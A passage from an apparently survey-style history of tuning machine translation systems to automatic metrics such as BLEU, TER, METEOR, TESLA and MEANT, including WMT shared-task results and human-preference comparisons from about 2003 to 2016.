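At 0.95, output B wins even though five of its words match nothing in the reference.

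Lavie and Agarwal searched for the parameter values that agreed best with human judgments. They used 3,978 judgments of six Arabic–English systems and tested the result on judgments from the following year. The correlation with the sum of adequacy and fluency rose from 0.570 to 0.578. Their method is much like MERT, with human scores as the target and three parameters in place of the feature weights. But as in the 2007 evaluation that Chiang and colleagues used, a handful of ordinary systems may give little evidence about how heavily to penalize padding.

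### Tuning metrics and output length

Mauser and colleagues tuned a Chinese–English system separately to each of five metrics. They trained its component models on about eight million sentence pairs, tuned the weights on NIST's 2002 test set, and tested on the sets from 2003, 2004 and 2005. Each set had about 1,000 sentences, each with four reference translations. They searched for the weights with the simplex method, as Cettolo and Federico had.

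Improvements on the development set carried over to new text. Tuning to BLEU gave a BLEU score of 38.9 on the 2002 set, and 37.1, 37.6 and 35.9 on the three test sets. For the 2005 set, Mauser and colleagues also scored every version of the system on every metric. Higher scores are better for BLEU and NIST, and lower scores for the other three.

| Tuning metric | Average output length (words) | BLEU | NIST | TER | WER | PER |
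|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.8 | 35.9 | 9.63 | 56.7 | 63.1 | 39.7 |
| NIST | 31.3 | 35.8 | 9.66 | 56.2 | 63.1 | 39.5 |
| TER | 29.2 | 34.6 | 9.41 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 40.4 |
| WER | 27.4 | 33.2 | 8.93 | 55.5 | 61.0 | 41.8 |
| PER | 31.9 | 35.1 | 9.59 | 57.3 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| BLEU + TER | 30.2 | 35.4 | 9.56 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 39.8 |

Tuning to a metric gave the best score on that metric, or close to it. The outputs differed most in length. Tuning to word error rate gave output 14% shorter than tuning to BLEU, the same bias that Och had found in 2003. Mauser and colleagues did not report the average length of the references, so the table doesn't show which length was right. They recommended tuning to the sum of BLEU and TER, which came close to the best score on every metric and gave output of intermediate length.

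They described all these versions as comparable in translation quality, but no human judged the output. The experiment shows that the choice of metric changes the translations, but it does not show which translations are better.

He and Way (2009), in *Improving the Objective Function in Minimum Error Rate Training*, found larger differences in length with METEOR and TER. Tuning a Chinese–English system to METEOR gave output 21% longer than the references, and tuning to TER gave output 23% shorter. In their example, the reference is "The house is small". The full translation "That is a small house" needs three edits, while "The house" needs only two, so TER, like word error rate, can reward omission.

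For French–English, tuning to METEOR made the output 9% too long. He and Way traced this partly to METEOR's word-order penalty, whose maximum, γ, was 0.28 for English and 1.0 for French. Raising γ to 1.0 for English cut the excess length to 3% and raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.9, about the same score as tuning to BLEU gave.

He and Way also found that, for an English–French system with one reference per sentence, tuning to METEOR gave higher BLEU scores than tuning to BLEU, both on the test set (25.1 against 24.3) and on the development set (30.6 against 30.2). Overfitting can't explain this, because the search for the highest BLEU score missed weights that scored higher on the development set itself. He and Way attributed this to the single reference, which makes BLEU a poor guide for the search. However, they reported no repeated tuning runs, and a bad run of MERT could cause a difference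 of this size.

### The 2010 comparison

Cer and colleagues compared many more tuning metrics, measured how much the results varied between runs, and asked people to judge the output. They used a Chinese–English system with 14 features and an Arabic–English system with 16. The metrics included five versions of BLEU, with maximum sequence lengths of one to five words, along with NIST, WER, TER, METEOR and blends such as BLEU minus TER. Every tuning run used the same random starting points, so that no system did better just because its starting points were different.

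They also used TERp, an extension of TER that can match stems, synonyms and paraphrases and has an adjustable cost for each kind of edit. TERp was among the top metrics in NIST's MetricsMATR competition, according to *Fluency, adequacy, or HTER?* (2009). They used the standard version of METEOR and a "ranking" version, which has an α of 0.95 and parameters fitted to human rankings of translations. They added a variant of each with α lowered to 0.5, to give precision and recall equal weight.

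The table shows some of the test scores. BLEU here is the usual version with sequences of up to four words.

| Tuning metric | Chinese: BLEU | Chinese: TER | Chinese: METEOR | Arabic: BLEU | Arabic: TER | Arabic: METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.8 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.1 | 45.3 | 49.7 |
| NIST | 31.7 | 75.2 | 43.1 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| WER | 29.9 | 71.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
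| TER | 28.8 | 71.3 | 38.7 | 45.6 | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| TERp | 28.3 | 71.8 | 38.5 | 45.4 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
| METEOR | 30.0 | 84.7 | 44.7 | 41.2 | 52.8 | 50.9 |
| METEOR-ranking | 30.7 | 82.7 | 44.6 | 42.8 | 49.9 | 51.0 |
| METEOR, α = 0.5 | 32.0 | 74.9 | 42.8 | 45.0 | 45.8 | 49.8 |

Tuning to one type of metric gave the best scores on metrics of that type, as in the earlier studies. Within a type, the exact version mattered less. For example, the Chinese system tuned to BLEU with sequences of up to three words scored 0.7 points higher on ordinary BLEU than the system tuned to ordinary BLEU.

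Systems tuned to BLEU or NIST also did fairly well on the other metrics. Systems tuned to standard METEOR did very badly on TER, and Chinese systems tuned to TER did badly on METEOR. Lowering METEOR's α to 0.5 removed most of this mismatch. *Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) introduced a more balanced version made for tuning.

Tuning to WER, TER or TERp gave nearly the same results, even though TER and TERp agree better with human judges than WER does. Cer and colleagues also tried TERpA, a version of TERp with edit costs fitted to human judgments. The system tuned to TERpA did slightly worse on TERpA than the system tuned to TER, with an error of 67.3 against 66.6. Tuning to TERpA took 393 hours, excluding decoding, compared with 24 hours for BLEU.

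To measure the noise, Cer and colleagues tuned the Chinese system five times to each of eight metrics, with new starting points. The standard deviation of the test BLEU score was 0.3 points for systems tuned to BLEU and 0.1 for METEOR with α = 0.5, but 1.4 for WER and 2.5 for TERp. They called WER and TERp risky metrics for tuning, but thought the differences between types of metric were still larger than the noise. The margin is small for TERp, since the system tuned to it scored 3.5 BLEU points below the one tuned to BLEU, less than one and a half times TERp's standard deviation.

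### What people preferred

Cer and colleagues then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The workers saw a reference translation and two machine translations of the same sentence, and chose the machine translation that was easier to read and better conveyed the reference's meaning. Three workers judged each pair of translations, and a weighted majority vote decided the winner. The evaluation covered 200 sentences per language and 25 pairs of tuning metrics, 15 for Chinese and 10 for Arabic.

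The table gives the share of sentences for which people preferred the system tuned to the first metric. The p-value is for whichever system people preferred more often.

| Pair of tuning metrics | Chinese–English (%) | Arabic–English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU over TERp | 57.5 (p = 0.02) | 49.0 (p = 0.42) |
| BLEU over METEOR-ranking | 54.5 (p = 0.11) | 62.0 (p < 0.001) |
| BLEU over METEOR | 47.5 (p = 0.26) | 54.5 (p = 0.11) |
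| BLEU over METEOR, α = 0.5 | 52.5 (p = 0.26) | 55.5 (p = 0.07) |
| NIST over BLEU | 52.0 (p = 0.31) | 51.5 (p = 0.36) |
| NIST over TERp | 55.0 (p = 0.09) | 56.0 (p = 0.05) |
| METEOR-ranking over TERp | 60.0 (p = 0.003) | Not reported |
| WER over TERp | 51.5 (p = 0.36) | 51.5 (p = 0.36) |

Only three of the 25 preferences were statistically significant, and none of the three favored another metric over BLEU. In Chinese–English, people preferred both BLEU tuning and METEOR-ranking tuning to TERp tuning. In Arabic–English, they preferred BLEU tuning to METEOR-ranking tuning.

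The p-values overstate the strength of these results. They match a one-sided test with no correction for the 25 comparisons. Under a standard correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 25, only the Arabic result remains significant. The comparison also seems to have used one tuned system per metric. TERp tuning was unstable, so TERp's poor result in Chinese may be partly due to a bad run.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the other systems were equally good either. If people truly preferred one system's output 55% of the time, a sample of 200 sentences would give a significant result only about a third of the time.

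A system that scored much worse on a rival metric was not always much worse to read. Lowering METEOR's α to 0.5 for Chinese–English cut TER by almost ten points, but people preferred the result only 54.5% of the time, a preference that was not statistically significant.

In all three comparisons with a significant preference, the preferred system had the higher BLEU score. TER gave the better score to the other system in both Chinese comparisons, as did METEOR in the Arabic one. In each of these errors, the system with the better score had been tuned to the same metric or a close relative. BLEU may have had a similar advantage in two of the comparisons, where the preferred system had been tuned to BLEU, but not in the comparison between METEOR-ranking and TERp, where neither system had been. Three cases are too few to rank the metrics.

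### Why agreement with judges was not enough

Cer and colleagues concluded that a metric's closer agreement with human judges doesn't guarantee that tuning to it will give better translations. They argued that this is because a new metric helps only if the system has features that let it produce what the metric rewards.

TER's treatment of block moves is an example. Suppose the reference opens with a time phrase. One candidate correctly moves the time phrase to the front, and another moves a place phrase the same distance to the front. TER scores them differently, but a feature that records only how far phrases move gives both the same value, so changing its weight discourages or allows both moves together. MERT only sets weights, so it can't make the system learn which phrase to move.

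This explanation fits the finding that tuning to WER, TER and TERp gave similar results, including in the human comparison. Cer and colleagues also suggested that the references seldom required long moves, and that using several references reduced the need for moves. They expected that systems built on syntax, or with many more features, might benefit from TER. They did not test this, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

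Output length may also have played a part. Mauser and colleagues and He and Way both found that TER tuning shortened the output, and readers may have disliked missing words. Cer and colleagues did not report output lengths, so their results can't distinguish this kind of metric exploitation from a lack of suitable features. They still advised researchers to tune to BLEU or NIST, and urged designers of new metrics to tune systems to those metrics and test the resulting translations.

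### A metric based on meaning

Padó, Cer and colleagues had tried tuning to a much more elaborate metric in *Measuring machine translation quality as semantic equivalence* (2009). The metric builds on textual entailment. One sentence entails another if a person who reads the first would infer that the second is most likely true. A very good translation and its reference should entail each other. If the translation leaves something out, it no longer entails the reference, and if it adds something, the reference no longer entails it.

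The entailment metric analyzes the grammar of the output and the reference, aligns their words and phrases, and computes about 70 features in each direction. The features record, for example, whether the main verbs correspond, whether one sentence negates something the other asserts, and whether the same people take part in the same events. Regression on human ratings gives each feature a weight. In one example, the reference was "I shall face that fact today" and the output was "Today I will face this reality". On a seven-point scale, the output received 6 from human judges, 6.1 from the entailment metric and 2.8 from a METEOR-based metric.

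For tuning, Padó and colleagues combined these features with scores from BLEU, NIST, TER and METEOR. They tested the combined metric by fitting it to human ratings for two source languages and predicting the ratings for a third. The table shows how well the predictions for individual sentences correlated with the actual ratings.

| Source language | BLEU-based score | METEOR-based score | Combined metric |
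|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.499 | 0.491 | 0.556 |
| Chinese | 0.539 | 0.611 | 0.627 |
| Arabic | 0.525 | 0.601 | 0.611 |

The entailment analysis took about four seconds per sentence. At that speed, scoring 100 candidates for each of 1,000 sentences takes between four and five days. Padó and colleagues stored and reused parts of the analysis, but each round of MERT still took four days on average, and full tuning would have taken more than a month. They therefore tuned the system to BLEU or TER first, then continued from those weights with the new metric and only ten candidates per sentence. This cut each round to about 11 hours.

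The Chinese–English system had 14 features and was tuned on NIST's 2002 data and tested on the 2003 and 2005 sets. Mechanical Turk workers preferred the version with the additional tuning 52.9% of the time over the one tuned to BLEU alone (p < 0.001) and 51.7% of the time over the one tuned to TER alone (p < 0.01). In one development sentence, the reference said that an interior minister had confirmed the shooting of a government adviser. The BLEU-tuned system produced "The senior adviser to the interior minister was shot dead", which got the relationship wrong but scored higher on BLEU than the other version's "Interior minister said the senior adviser was shot".

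This somewhat supports Och's hope, since tuning to a metric that agreed better with judges gave output that people preferred, though in only 52.9% of comparisons. The short candidate lists may have limited the gain, because they left the search little room to move away from the starting weights. Padó and colleagues also reported no control with a second stage of tuning to the original metric, so some of the gain might have come from the additional search. They expected larger gains from systems with richer features, as Cer and colleagues did a year later.

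### Human judgments inside the tuning loop

Another way to close the gap between metrics and human judges is to tune to human judgments directly. In *Feasibility of Human-in-the-loop Minimum Error Rate Training* (2009), Zaidan and Callison-Burch estimated the time and money this would take if people corrected every candidate by hand. At ten seconds and ten cents per candidate, 100 candidates for each of 1,000 sentences would take 35 eight-hour days and cost $10,000, and each new round of tuning would add to the cost.

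Candidate translations of the same sentence share most of their phrases, so Zaidan and Callison-Burch had people judge phrases instead of whole translations. Their metric, RYPT, is the share of nodes in the source sentence's parse tree that have an acceptable translation. Each node is a grammatical part of the sentence. A sentence with 18 nodes, 13 of them acceptably translated, scores 13/18, or 0.72.

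They saved on judgments in two ways:

- A judgment applies to every candidate for that sentence. If a worker accepts "the patient" for the German "der patient", the program accepts it in "the patient was isolated" and "the patient has been isolated" alike.
- A judgment spreads through the tree. If a phrase is acceptable, the program assumes its parts are too. If a phrase is unacceptable, it assumes the same of any larger phrase that contains it.

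They tested this on 250 German sentences, with candidates from a MERT run that had tuned a system to BLEU. According to Zaidan's *Crowdsourcing Annotation for Machine Learning in Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2012), about 53 judgments per sentence were enough to score 300 candidates. Collecting the judgments took 115 workers four days and cost $81.44, or about $326 per 1,000 sentences. Direct judgments covered 39.4% of the nodes, and spreading them through the trees raised this to 72.9%. On a smaller set with full judgments, the spread labels matched the workers' majority judgment 84% of the time.

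Zaidan and Callison-Burch then chose the best candidate for each sentence by RYPT and by BLEU, and asked people which translation was better. People preferred RYPT's candidate in 46.1% of judgments and BLEU's in 36.0%, and rated them equal in the rest. These judges saw the reference translation, which probably favored BLEU, since BLEU's candidate tended to share words with the reference. When workers in Germany judged from the source sentence alone, they preferred RYPT's candidate in 45.2% of judgments and BLEU's in 29.2%.

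The test also favored RYPT because BLEU is unreliable on single sentences, whereas tuning computes it over a whole set. The test doesn't show how well RYPT would work as a tuning metric. Workers judged only phrases of up to four source words, so RYPT gives little information about whether good phrases appear in a sensible order. Tuning to it might favor sentences made of acceptable phrases in the wrong order, and each new round could produce phrases that nobody had judged.

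Zaidan and Callison-Burch left a complete MERT run for future work. Cer and colleagues suspected that RYPT would give better results than the automatic metrics they compared, though they expected its benefit to depend on the system's features as well. In Zaidan's 2012 thesis, tuning to RYPT was still future work, and the metric had been tested only by using it to choose among existing candidates.

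## Later rivals to BLEU and the shared tuning tasks, 2011 to 2016

The 2010 comparison found no metric that people clearly preferred to BLEU for tuning, and the entailment metric of 2009 was too slow for everyday use. In *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*, Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011) reported that people preferred translations from systems tuned to TESLA, a family of metrics from their group at the National University of Singapore. Tuning to the simplest version of TESLA took less than 18 hours.

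### How TESLA scores a translation

The simplest version, TESLA-M, compares sequences of one to three words in the output with those in the reference. Each sequence starts with a weight of 1, and the metric multiplies that weight by 0.1 for every function word, such as "the" or "of". "Old town" therefore counts ten times as much as "the town".

BLEU matches only identical word sequences, while TESLA-M also gives partial credit for similar ones. According to *TESLA at WMT 2011* (Dahlmeier, Liu and Ng, 2011), it gives forms of the same word a similarity of 1. Different words get 0.5 if they are the same part of speech, and another 0.5 if WordNet lists them as synonyms. The similarity of two longer sequences is the average over their word pairs, or zero if any pair scores zero.

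The program then links output sequences to reference sequences so that the total of weight times similarity is as high as possible. It may divide a sequence's weight among several links but can't exceed it. This is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve exactly and quickly. Dividing the total by the weight of the output gives precision, and by the weight of the reference gives recall. The metric combines them into an F-score with METEOR's formula, setting α to 0.8 to favor recall.

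Suppose the reference is "the minister visited the old town" and the output is "the minister left the town". Counting single words only, the reference has a weight of 4.2 and the output 3.2. "Left" and "visited" are different verbs in the same tense, so their match counts 0.5. The output's other four words match exactly, so the total matched weight is 2.7. Precision is 0.844, recall is 0.643 and F is 0.675.

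The formula makes omissions cost much more than additions:

| Change to the output | F |
|---|---|
| None | 0.675 |
| Add an unneeded "the" | 0.672 |
| Drop a correct "the" | 0.653 |
| Add a content word that matches nothing | 0.643 |
| Drop "town" | 0.447 |

The full version, TESLA-F, also recognizes paraphrases. It uses phrase tables to map the output and the reference into another language, such as French, and compares them there. It adds a language model score and learns the weight of each part from human rankings of translations. In the 2010 WMT evaluation, the rank correlation between TESLA-M and human judges was 0.93 for translation both into and out of English. BLEU's correlation was 0.89 into English and 0.80 out of English.

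### Judges prefer TESLA

Liu and colleagues tuned Joshua, an open-source hierarchical system, to BLEU, TER, TESLA-M and TESLA-F. They trained it on 85,000 to 100,000 sentence pairs for each of three language pairs, tuned it with Z-MERT on 2,525 sentences and tested it on 2,489, with one reference per sentence. Twelve judges, four per language pair, saw the source and the reference and ranked the four outputs for each of the first 200 test sentences.

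The table shows how often judges preferred each system in a pair. The remaining judgments were ties.

| Comparison (%) | French–English | Spanish–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESLA-M against BLEU | 52.1 to 29.1 | 50.6 to 31.0 | 36.9 to 28.1 |
| TESLA-F against BLEU | 52.3 to 28.0 | 50.8 to 24.4 | 35.3 to 27.3 |
| BLEU against TER | 11.4 to 6.5 | 25.8 to 22.3 | 21.8 to 18.4 |
| How often two judges agreed | 68.5 | 61.2 | 39.7 |

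Both versions of TESLA beat BLEU in all three languages, and Liu and colleagues found every one of these preferences significant at the 1% level. If each of the 200 sentences counts only once, the French and Spanish margins remain significant but the German margin does not. Two German–English judges agreed only slightly more often than the 33.3% expected by chance.

People preferred the translations from systems tuned to TESLA-M, but those systems scored worse on BLEU and TER than systems tuned to BLEU. Tuning to TESLA-M lowered the BLEU score on the test set by 2.3 to 4.1 points and raised TER by 3.3 to 7.3 points.

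### Recall, length or a single reference

The systems' outputs differed most visibly in length. Across the three language pairs, sentences averaged 26.6 words with TESLA-M tuning, 22.4 with BLEU and 21.7 with TER. The references averaged about 22 words, so the BLEU-tuned output was nearly the right length and the TESLA-M-tuned output was about 21% too long.

When Liu and colleagues read the translations, however, they often found those from the systems tuned to BLEU and TER too short, while those from the systems tuned to TESLA did not seem padded. The BLEU-tuned system had dropped function words and chosen shorter paraphrases. One of its outputs began "but the expense of a debt of the state", where the TESLA-M system had "but at the expense of a greater debt of the state".

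Liu and colleagues suggested that BLEU's brevity penalty is too weak and that TESLA's emphasis on recall corrects this. They were surprised that TESLA's systems handled function words well, since the metric gives these words so little weight. They proposed that the low weight lets the language model choose function words freely. TESLA's penalty for omissions may also have helped, since in the example above dropping a correct "the" lowers the score more than six times as much as adding an unneeded one. Liu and colleagues planned to give BLEU a stronger length penalty, more emphasis on recall and less weight on function words, which would have helped to separate these causes.

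Emphasis on recall can't be the whole explanation, since the versions of METEOR that favored recall in the 2010 comparison did not beat BLEU with human judges. Another possible cause is the single reference, which He and Way had blamed for BLEU's poor performance in tuning. Liu and colleagues reported only one tuned system per metric, so some of the difference may come from chance variation between tuning runs.

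### A version of METEOR for tuning

Denkowski and Lavie studied the effect of recall more directly by tuning one system to four versions of METEOR 1.3. They fitted one version to human rankings of translations, one to human adequacy scores, and one to H-TER, the number of edits a person needs to correct the output. They set the parameters of the fourth, the tuning version, by hand to balance precision with recall, content words with function words, and word choice with word order.

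Denkowski and Lavie tuned a phrase-based Urdu–English system with a single reference translation, averaging three runs for each metric. The table orders the METEOR versions by α, which sets the emphasis on recall.

| Tuning metric | α | Newswire BLEU | Newswire TER | Weblog BLEU | Weblog TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | | 23.67 | 72.48 | 17.10 | 76.28 |
| TER | | 25.35 | 59.72 | 17.07 | 64.32 |
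| BLEU and TER combined | | 26.25 | 61.66 | 18.14 | 65.77 |
| METEOR, H-TER version | 0.40 | 25.23 | 66.71 | 18.12 | 70.47 |
| METEOR, tuning version | 0.50 | 24.89 | 69.54 | 18.07 | 73.83 |
| METEOR, adequacy version | 0.75 | 22.86 | 77.27 | 16.76 | 81.63 |
| METEOR, ranking version | 0.85 | 19.28 | 94.64 | 14.34 | 98.86 |

BLEU and TER scores get worse as α rises. Tuning to METEOR's tuning version gave better BLEU and TER scores than tuning to BLEU did, and a better score on an older version of METEOR. Tuning to the ranking version, which agrees well with human rankings, gave by far the worst BLEU and TER scores.

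Denkowski and Lavie explained that developers fit evaluation metrics to the output of finished systems, most of them tuned to BLEU, and that the parameters that best separate those outputs are often lopsided. During tuning, MERT exploits this bias and finds "pathological translations" that score badly on other metrics. They concluded that metric versions fitted to human judgments work poorly for tuning, except the H-TER version, which beat BLEU tuning on every metric they used. The harm came from a heavy emphasis on recall, which two of the three fits to human judgments produced.

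No one judged these outputs by hand, but later that year people judged a system tuned to the new version of METEOR in a shared task that also included TESLA.

### The 2011 tunable metrics task

WMT ran this test as a pilot to find out whether metrics that agree better with human judges also lead to better translations when a system is tuned to them. In the call for entries, *Invitation-only Task* (2011), the organizers looked for teams willing to take part in an experiment and asked each to spend about eight hours judging translations.

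Every team received the same Urdu–English Joshua system, a development set with four references per sentence and a copy of Z-MERT. The teams added their own metrics to Z-MERT, tuned the system and returned the weights with translations of 883 test sentences. Six teams entered:

- TESLA-F, from Singapore.
- The tuning version of METEOR, from Carnegie Mellon University.
- CDER, an edit-distance measure that allows blocks of words to move, from RWTH Aachen.
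- DCP, which uses grammatical structure, from Stanford.
- A combination of BLEU and SemPOS, which compares content words, from Charles University in Prague.
- ROSE, which its developers fitted to human judgments, from Sheffield.

The organizers added two baselines tuned to BLEU, one with all four references and one with a single reference. The results come from *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011). The first two columns cover comparisons with all the other systems and the human reference, and the last three cover comparisons with the four-reference BLEU baseline alone.

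| Tuning metric | Won or tied (%) | Won (%) | Preferred to BLEU (%) | BLEU preferred (%) | Tied with BLEU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, four references | 79 | 28 | | | |
| BLEU, one reference | 77 | 27 | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| METEOR | 76 | 27 | 11 | 9 | 80 |
| CDER | 76 | 26 | 13 | 22 | 65 |
| SemPOS and BLEU | 74 | 29 | 20 | 23 | 57 |
| DCP | 73 | 27 | 14 | 17 | 69 |
| TESLA-F | 68 | 28 | 19 | 32 | 49 |
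| ROSE | 5 | 0 | 1 | 93 | 6 |

BLEU came first on the official score, which counts ties as well as wins, but the METEOR, SemPOS and DCP systems were not significantly worse. The ROSE system produced very long and faulty output, possibly because of a programming error. Judges saw no difference in 47% of the comparisons between systems, against 21% in that year's European translation tasks. The METEOR system beat the BLEU system in Denkowski and Lavie's automatic scores, but judges found the two equal 80% of the time.

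The official score favors systems whose output resembles that of the others, because such systems tie more often. TESLA-F had fewer ties, so it came seventh of eight on the official score but shared second place when only wins counted. In the direct comparison with BLEU, which does not have this problem, judges preferred BLEU 32% of the time and TESLA-F 19%.

This result weakens two of the explanations for TESLA's earlier success. In an experiment with part of the same development data, Dahlmeier and colleagues found that tuning to TESLA-F produced 22.5 words per sentence and tuning to BLEU produced 18.7, while the references averaged 19.8. TESLA-F's output was again longer, but this time people preferred the shorter output. Having only one reference also seems less important, because tuning to BLEU with one reference did nearly as well as with four.

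Neither point is conclusive, because, as the organizers noted, Urdu–English translation was so poor in 2011 that judges may have struggled to choose between two bad translations. Dahlmeier and colleagues also cited the reference translations, which were worse than those in WMT's news tests, and TESLA-F's internal weights, which it had learned from 2008 rankings in other languages. TESLA-M has no such weights, but judges did not evaluate a system tuned to it.

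### Who did what to whom

MEANT compares the events described in the output and the reference instead of counting word sequences. A program finds the verbs in both sentences and labels who did what to whom, when, where and why. MEANT then aligns the events and computes a weighted F-score for the parts that match.

Lo, Addanki and colleagues (2013), in *Improving machine translation by training against an automatic semantic frame based evaluation*, tuned a Chinese–English system separately to MEANT, BLEU and TER. They did this on newswire with four references, and again on web forum posts with one reference. MEANT requires labeling events, which is slow, so they gave it only ten candidates per sentence in each round, compared with 100 for the other metrics. This kept a round of MEANT tuning to about 1.6 hours, nearly the same as for BLEU.

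In one sentence, Hamas militants take the Gaza Strip and the Palestinian Authority imposes a state of emergency. The BLEU-tuned system turned both verbs into nouns. The TER-tuned system dropped the second verb and so linked the Palestinian Authority to the wrong event. The MEANT-tuned system kept both verbs.

Two evaluators then picked the most adequate translation for each of 150 sentences of each type. The table gives the number of sentences for which each system was the sole winner.

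| Tuning metric | Newswire, evaluators 1 and 2 | Forum posts, evaluators 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MEANT | 55, 56 | 59, 68 |
| BLEU | 37, 42 | 47, 42 |
| TER | 22, 24 | 28, 23 |

Both evaluators chose the MEANT-tuned system most often. Lo and colleagues reported that its advantage over the BLEU-tuned system was significant at the 95% level for forum posts but only at the 80% level for newswire, below the usual standard. They had expected forum posts to be harder for MEANT because informal language makes the labeling less reliable.

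The automatic scores make it unclear what caused the preference. On the full newswire test set, the system tuned to MEANT scored 0.1676 on MEANT and the system tuned to BLEU scored 0.1667, so tuning to MEANT barely raised the MEANT score. On the 150 sentences the evaluators read, the scores were 0.1633 and 0.1564, a gap almost eight times as large. For the forum posts, the gap was nearly five times as large in the sample as in the full test set. The sentences were sampled at random, but by chance they seem to have suited the MEANT-tuned system better than the rest of the test set did.

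Tuning to MEANT lowered the BLEU score from 29.85 to 25.91 on newswire and from 9.58 to 7.92 on forum posts. Lo and colleagues left BLEU, NIST and METEOR out of their comparison with BLEU tuning because a system tuned to BLEU has an advantage on similar metrics. That is reasonable, but it leaves few independent metrics. TER was slightly worse on newswire with MEANT tuning. Lo, Beloucif and Wu later reported gains on commonly used automatic metrics in *Improving machine translation into Chinese by tuning against Chinese MEANT* (2013).

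### Tuning to several metrics at once

Tuning to several metrics should make any one of them harder to exploit if each has different weaknesses. Mauser and colleagues had already recommended adding BLEU and TER, and the combination did well in Denkowski and Lavie's experiment. But Duh, Sudoh and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to Translate with Multiple Objectives* (2012) that a weighted sum can't reach every reasonable compromise between metrics.

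Suppose three candidates score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) on two metrics. The third is a reasonable compromise, since neither of the others beats it on both metrics. But a weighted average never selects it, because its average is always 0.45 and, whatever the weights, at least one of the others averages 0.5 or more.

Duh and colleagues instead used Pareto optimality, an idea from economics. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Their method modifies PRO, the ranking optimizer. In each round, it finds the Pareto-optimal candidates for every sentence and trains the weights to rank these above the others. It keeps the weights from all rounds, discards any set that isn't Pareto-optimal, and lets the user choose among the rest, so users don't have to decide in advance how much each metric matters.

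They tried the method on English–Japanese medical abstracts, using BLEU and RIBES, a metric that mainly measures word order, and on Chinese–English news, using BLEU and TER. In both cases, it generally gave better combinations of scores than weighted sums did, but the metrics still conflicted. On the abstracts, one choice of weights scored 0.265 on BLEU and 0.665 on RIBES, and another scored 0.255 and 0.675.

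Tuning to RIBES alone reached a RIBES score of 0.68, while tuning to BLEU and RIBES together reached 0.685. Duh and colleagues explained that small changes in word order cause large jumps in RIBES, so the search for the best RIBES score got stuck within three rounds. Adding BLEU gave the search more varied solutions and let it continue past that point. A metric can therefore fail in tuning because it is hard to optimize, even if it measures quality well. These comparisons used metric scores on the development sets and did not test whether readers preferred the results.

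### The tuning tasks of 2015 and 2016

WMT returned to tuning with a shared task in 2015 and a much larger one in 2016. The organizers again supplied a complete system and asked teams to set its weights, but teams could now change the optimizer as well as the metric.

The 2016 task covered translation between Czech and English, with four entries into English and eight into Czech. Each direction also had two baselines tuned to BLEU, one with MERT and one with MIRA. Human judges compared the outputs, and the TrueSkill rating method turned their choices into scores, where higher is better.

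| System | Czech–English, human score | Czech–English, BLEU | English–Czech, human score | English–Czech, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU baseline with MIRA | 0.114 | 22.73 | 0.160 | 15.12 |
| AFRL | 0.095 | 22.90 | 0.139 and 0.136 | 14.84 and 15.02 |
| NRC-NNBLEU | 0.090 | 23.10 | | |
| NRC-MEANT | 0.073 | 22.60 | | |
| BEER | 0.032 | 22.46 | 0.152 | 14.69 |
| BLEU baseline with MERT | 0.000 | 22.51 | 0.151 | 14.93 |
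| DCU | | | 0.134 | 14.34 |
| FJFI-PSO | | | 0.127 | 14.68 |

AFRL, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, entered two systems for translation into Czech. NRC is Canada's National Research Council. BEER is a metric that researchers at the University of Amsterdam trained on human rankings. Three more entries for translation into Czech, all from one team, were far behind, with human scores from −0.433 to −1.327 and BLEU scores of 7.95 or lower.

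The BLEU baseline tuned with MIRA came first in both directions. The BLEU baseline tuned with MERT came last into English and third into Czech. The organizers concluded that MIRA was consistently better than MERT, but that there were very few clear differences between systems in the human evaluation.

For translation into English, the MEANT and BEER entries scored higher than the BLEU baseline tuned with MERT but lower than the one tuned with MIRA, so a comparison with only the MERT baseline would have made them look like improvements over tuning to BLEU. The earlier TESLA and MEANT studies both used MERT for their BLEU baselines, so a better optimizer might have produced some of the same gains while still tuning to BLEU.

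### The verdict of the 2016 survey

In a survey accepted in October 2015, Neubig and Watanabe listed the choice of tuning metric among the field's unsolved problems. Many metrics agreed with human judges better than BLEU did when scoring the output of existing systems, but few results showed that tuning to any of them gave consistent improvements in human evaluations.

Neubig and Watanabe also wrote that BLEU-tuned systems had "proved superior" in the 2010 comparison and the 2011 task. This overstates the results, since few of the 2010 preferences were significant and several 2011 systems were statistically tied with BLEU. They cited the TESLA and MEANT studies as evidence to the contrary. The designers of those metrics ran both studies, and when WMT's organizers ran the comparisons, neither metric beat the best BLEU baseline.

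## Direct metric optimization in neural translation, 2016 to 2026

While WMT was running its tuning tasks, neural systems were replacing phrase-based ones. A neural translation system is a single network that reads the source sentence and predicts the translation one word or piece of a word at a time. It has millions of parameters, and recent systems have billions. Developers train all of them together by maximum likelihood, adjusting them to maximize the probability the network gives the reference translations.

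This left no role for MERT, which could set only a few dozen weights. It also brought back the problem Och had set out to solve, because making the references more probable does not necessarily improve the system's output. Some developers have since added a second stage of training that starts from the likelihood-trained network and optimizes it for a metric. Others leave the network unchanged, generate many candidates with it, and use a metric to choose among them.

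### Training to reduce expected error

Adjusting millions of parameters requires a gradient, and the BLEU score of the winning candidate doesn't provide a useful one. Shen and colleagues solved this in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) with an objective that has the same form as Och's smoothed error count:

R(θ) = Σₛ Σₖ Δ(eₛ,ₖ, rₛ) × p(eₛ,ₖ | fₛ; θ)^α / Σⱼ p(eₛ,ⱼ | fₛ; θ)^α

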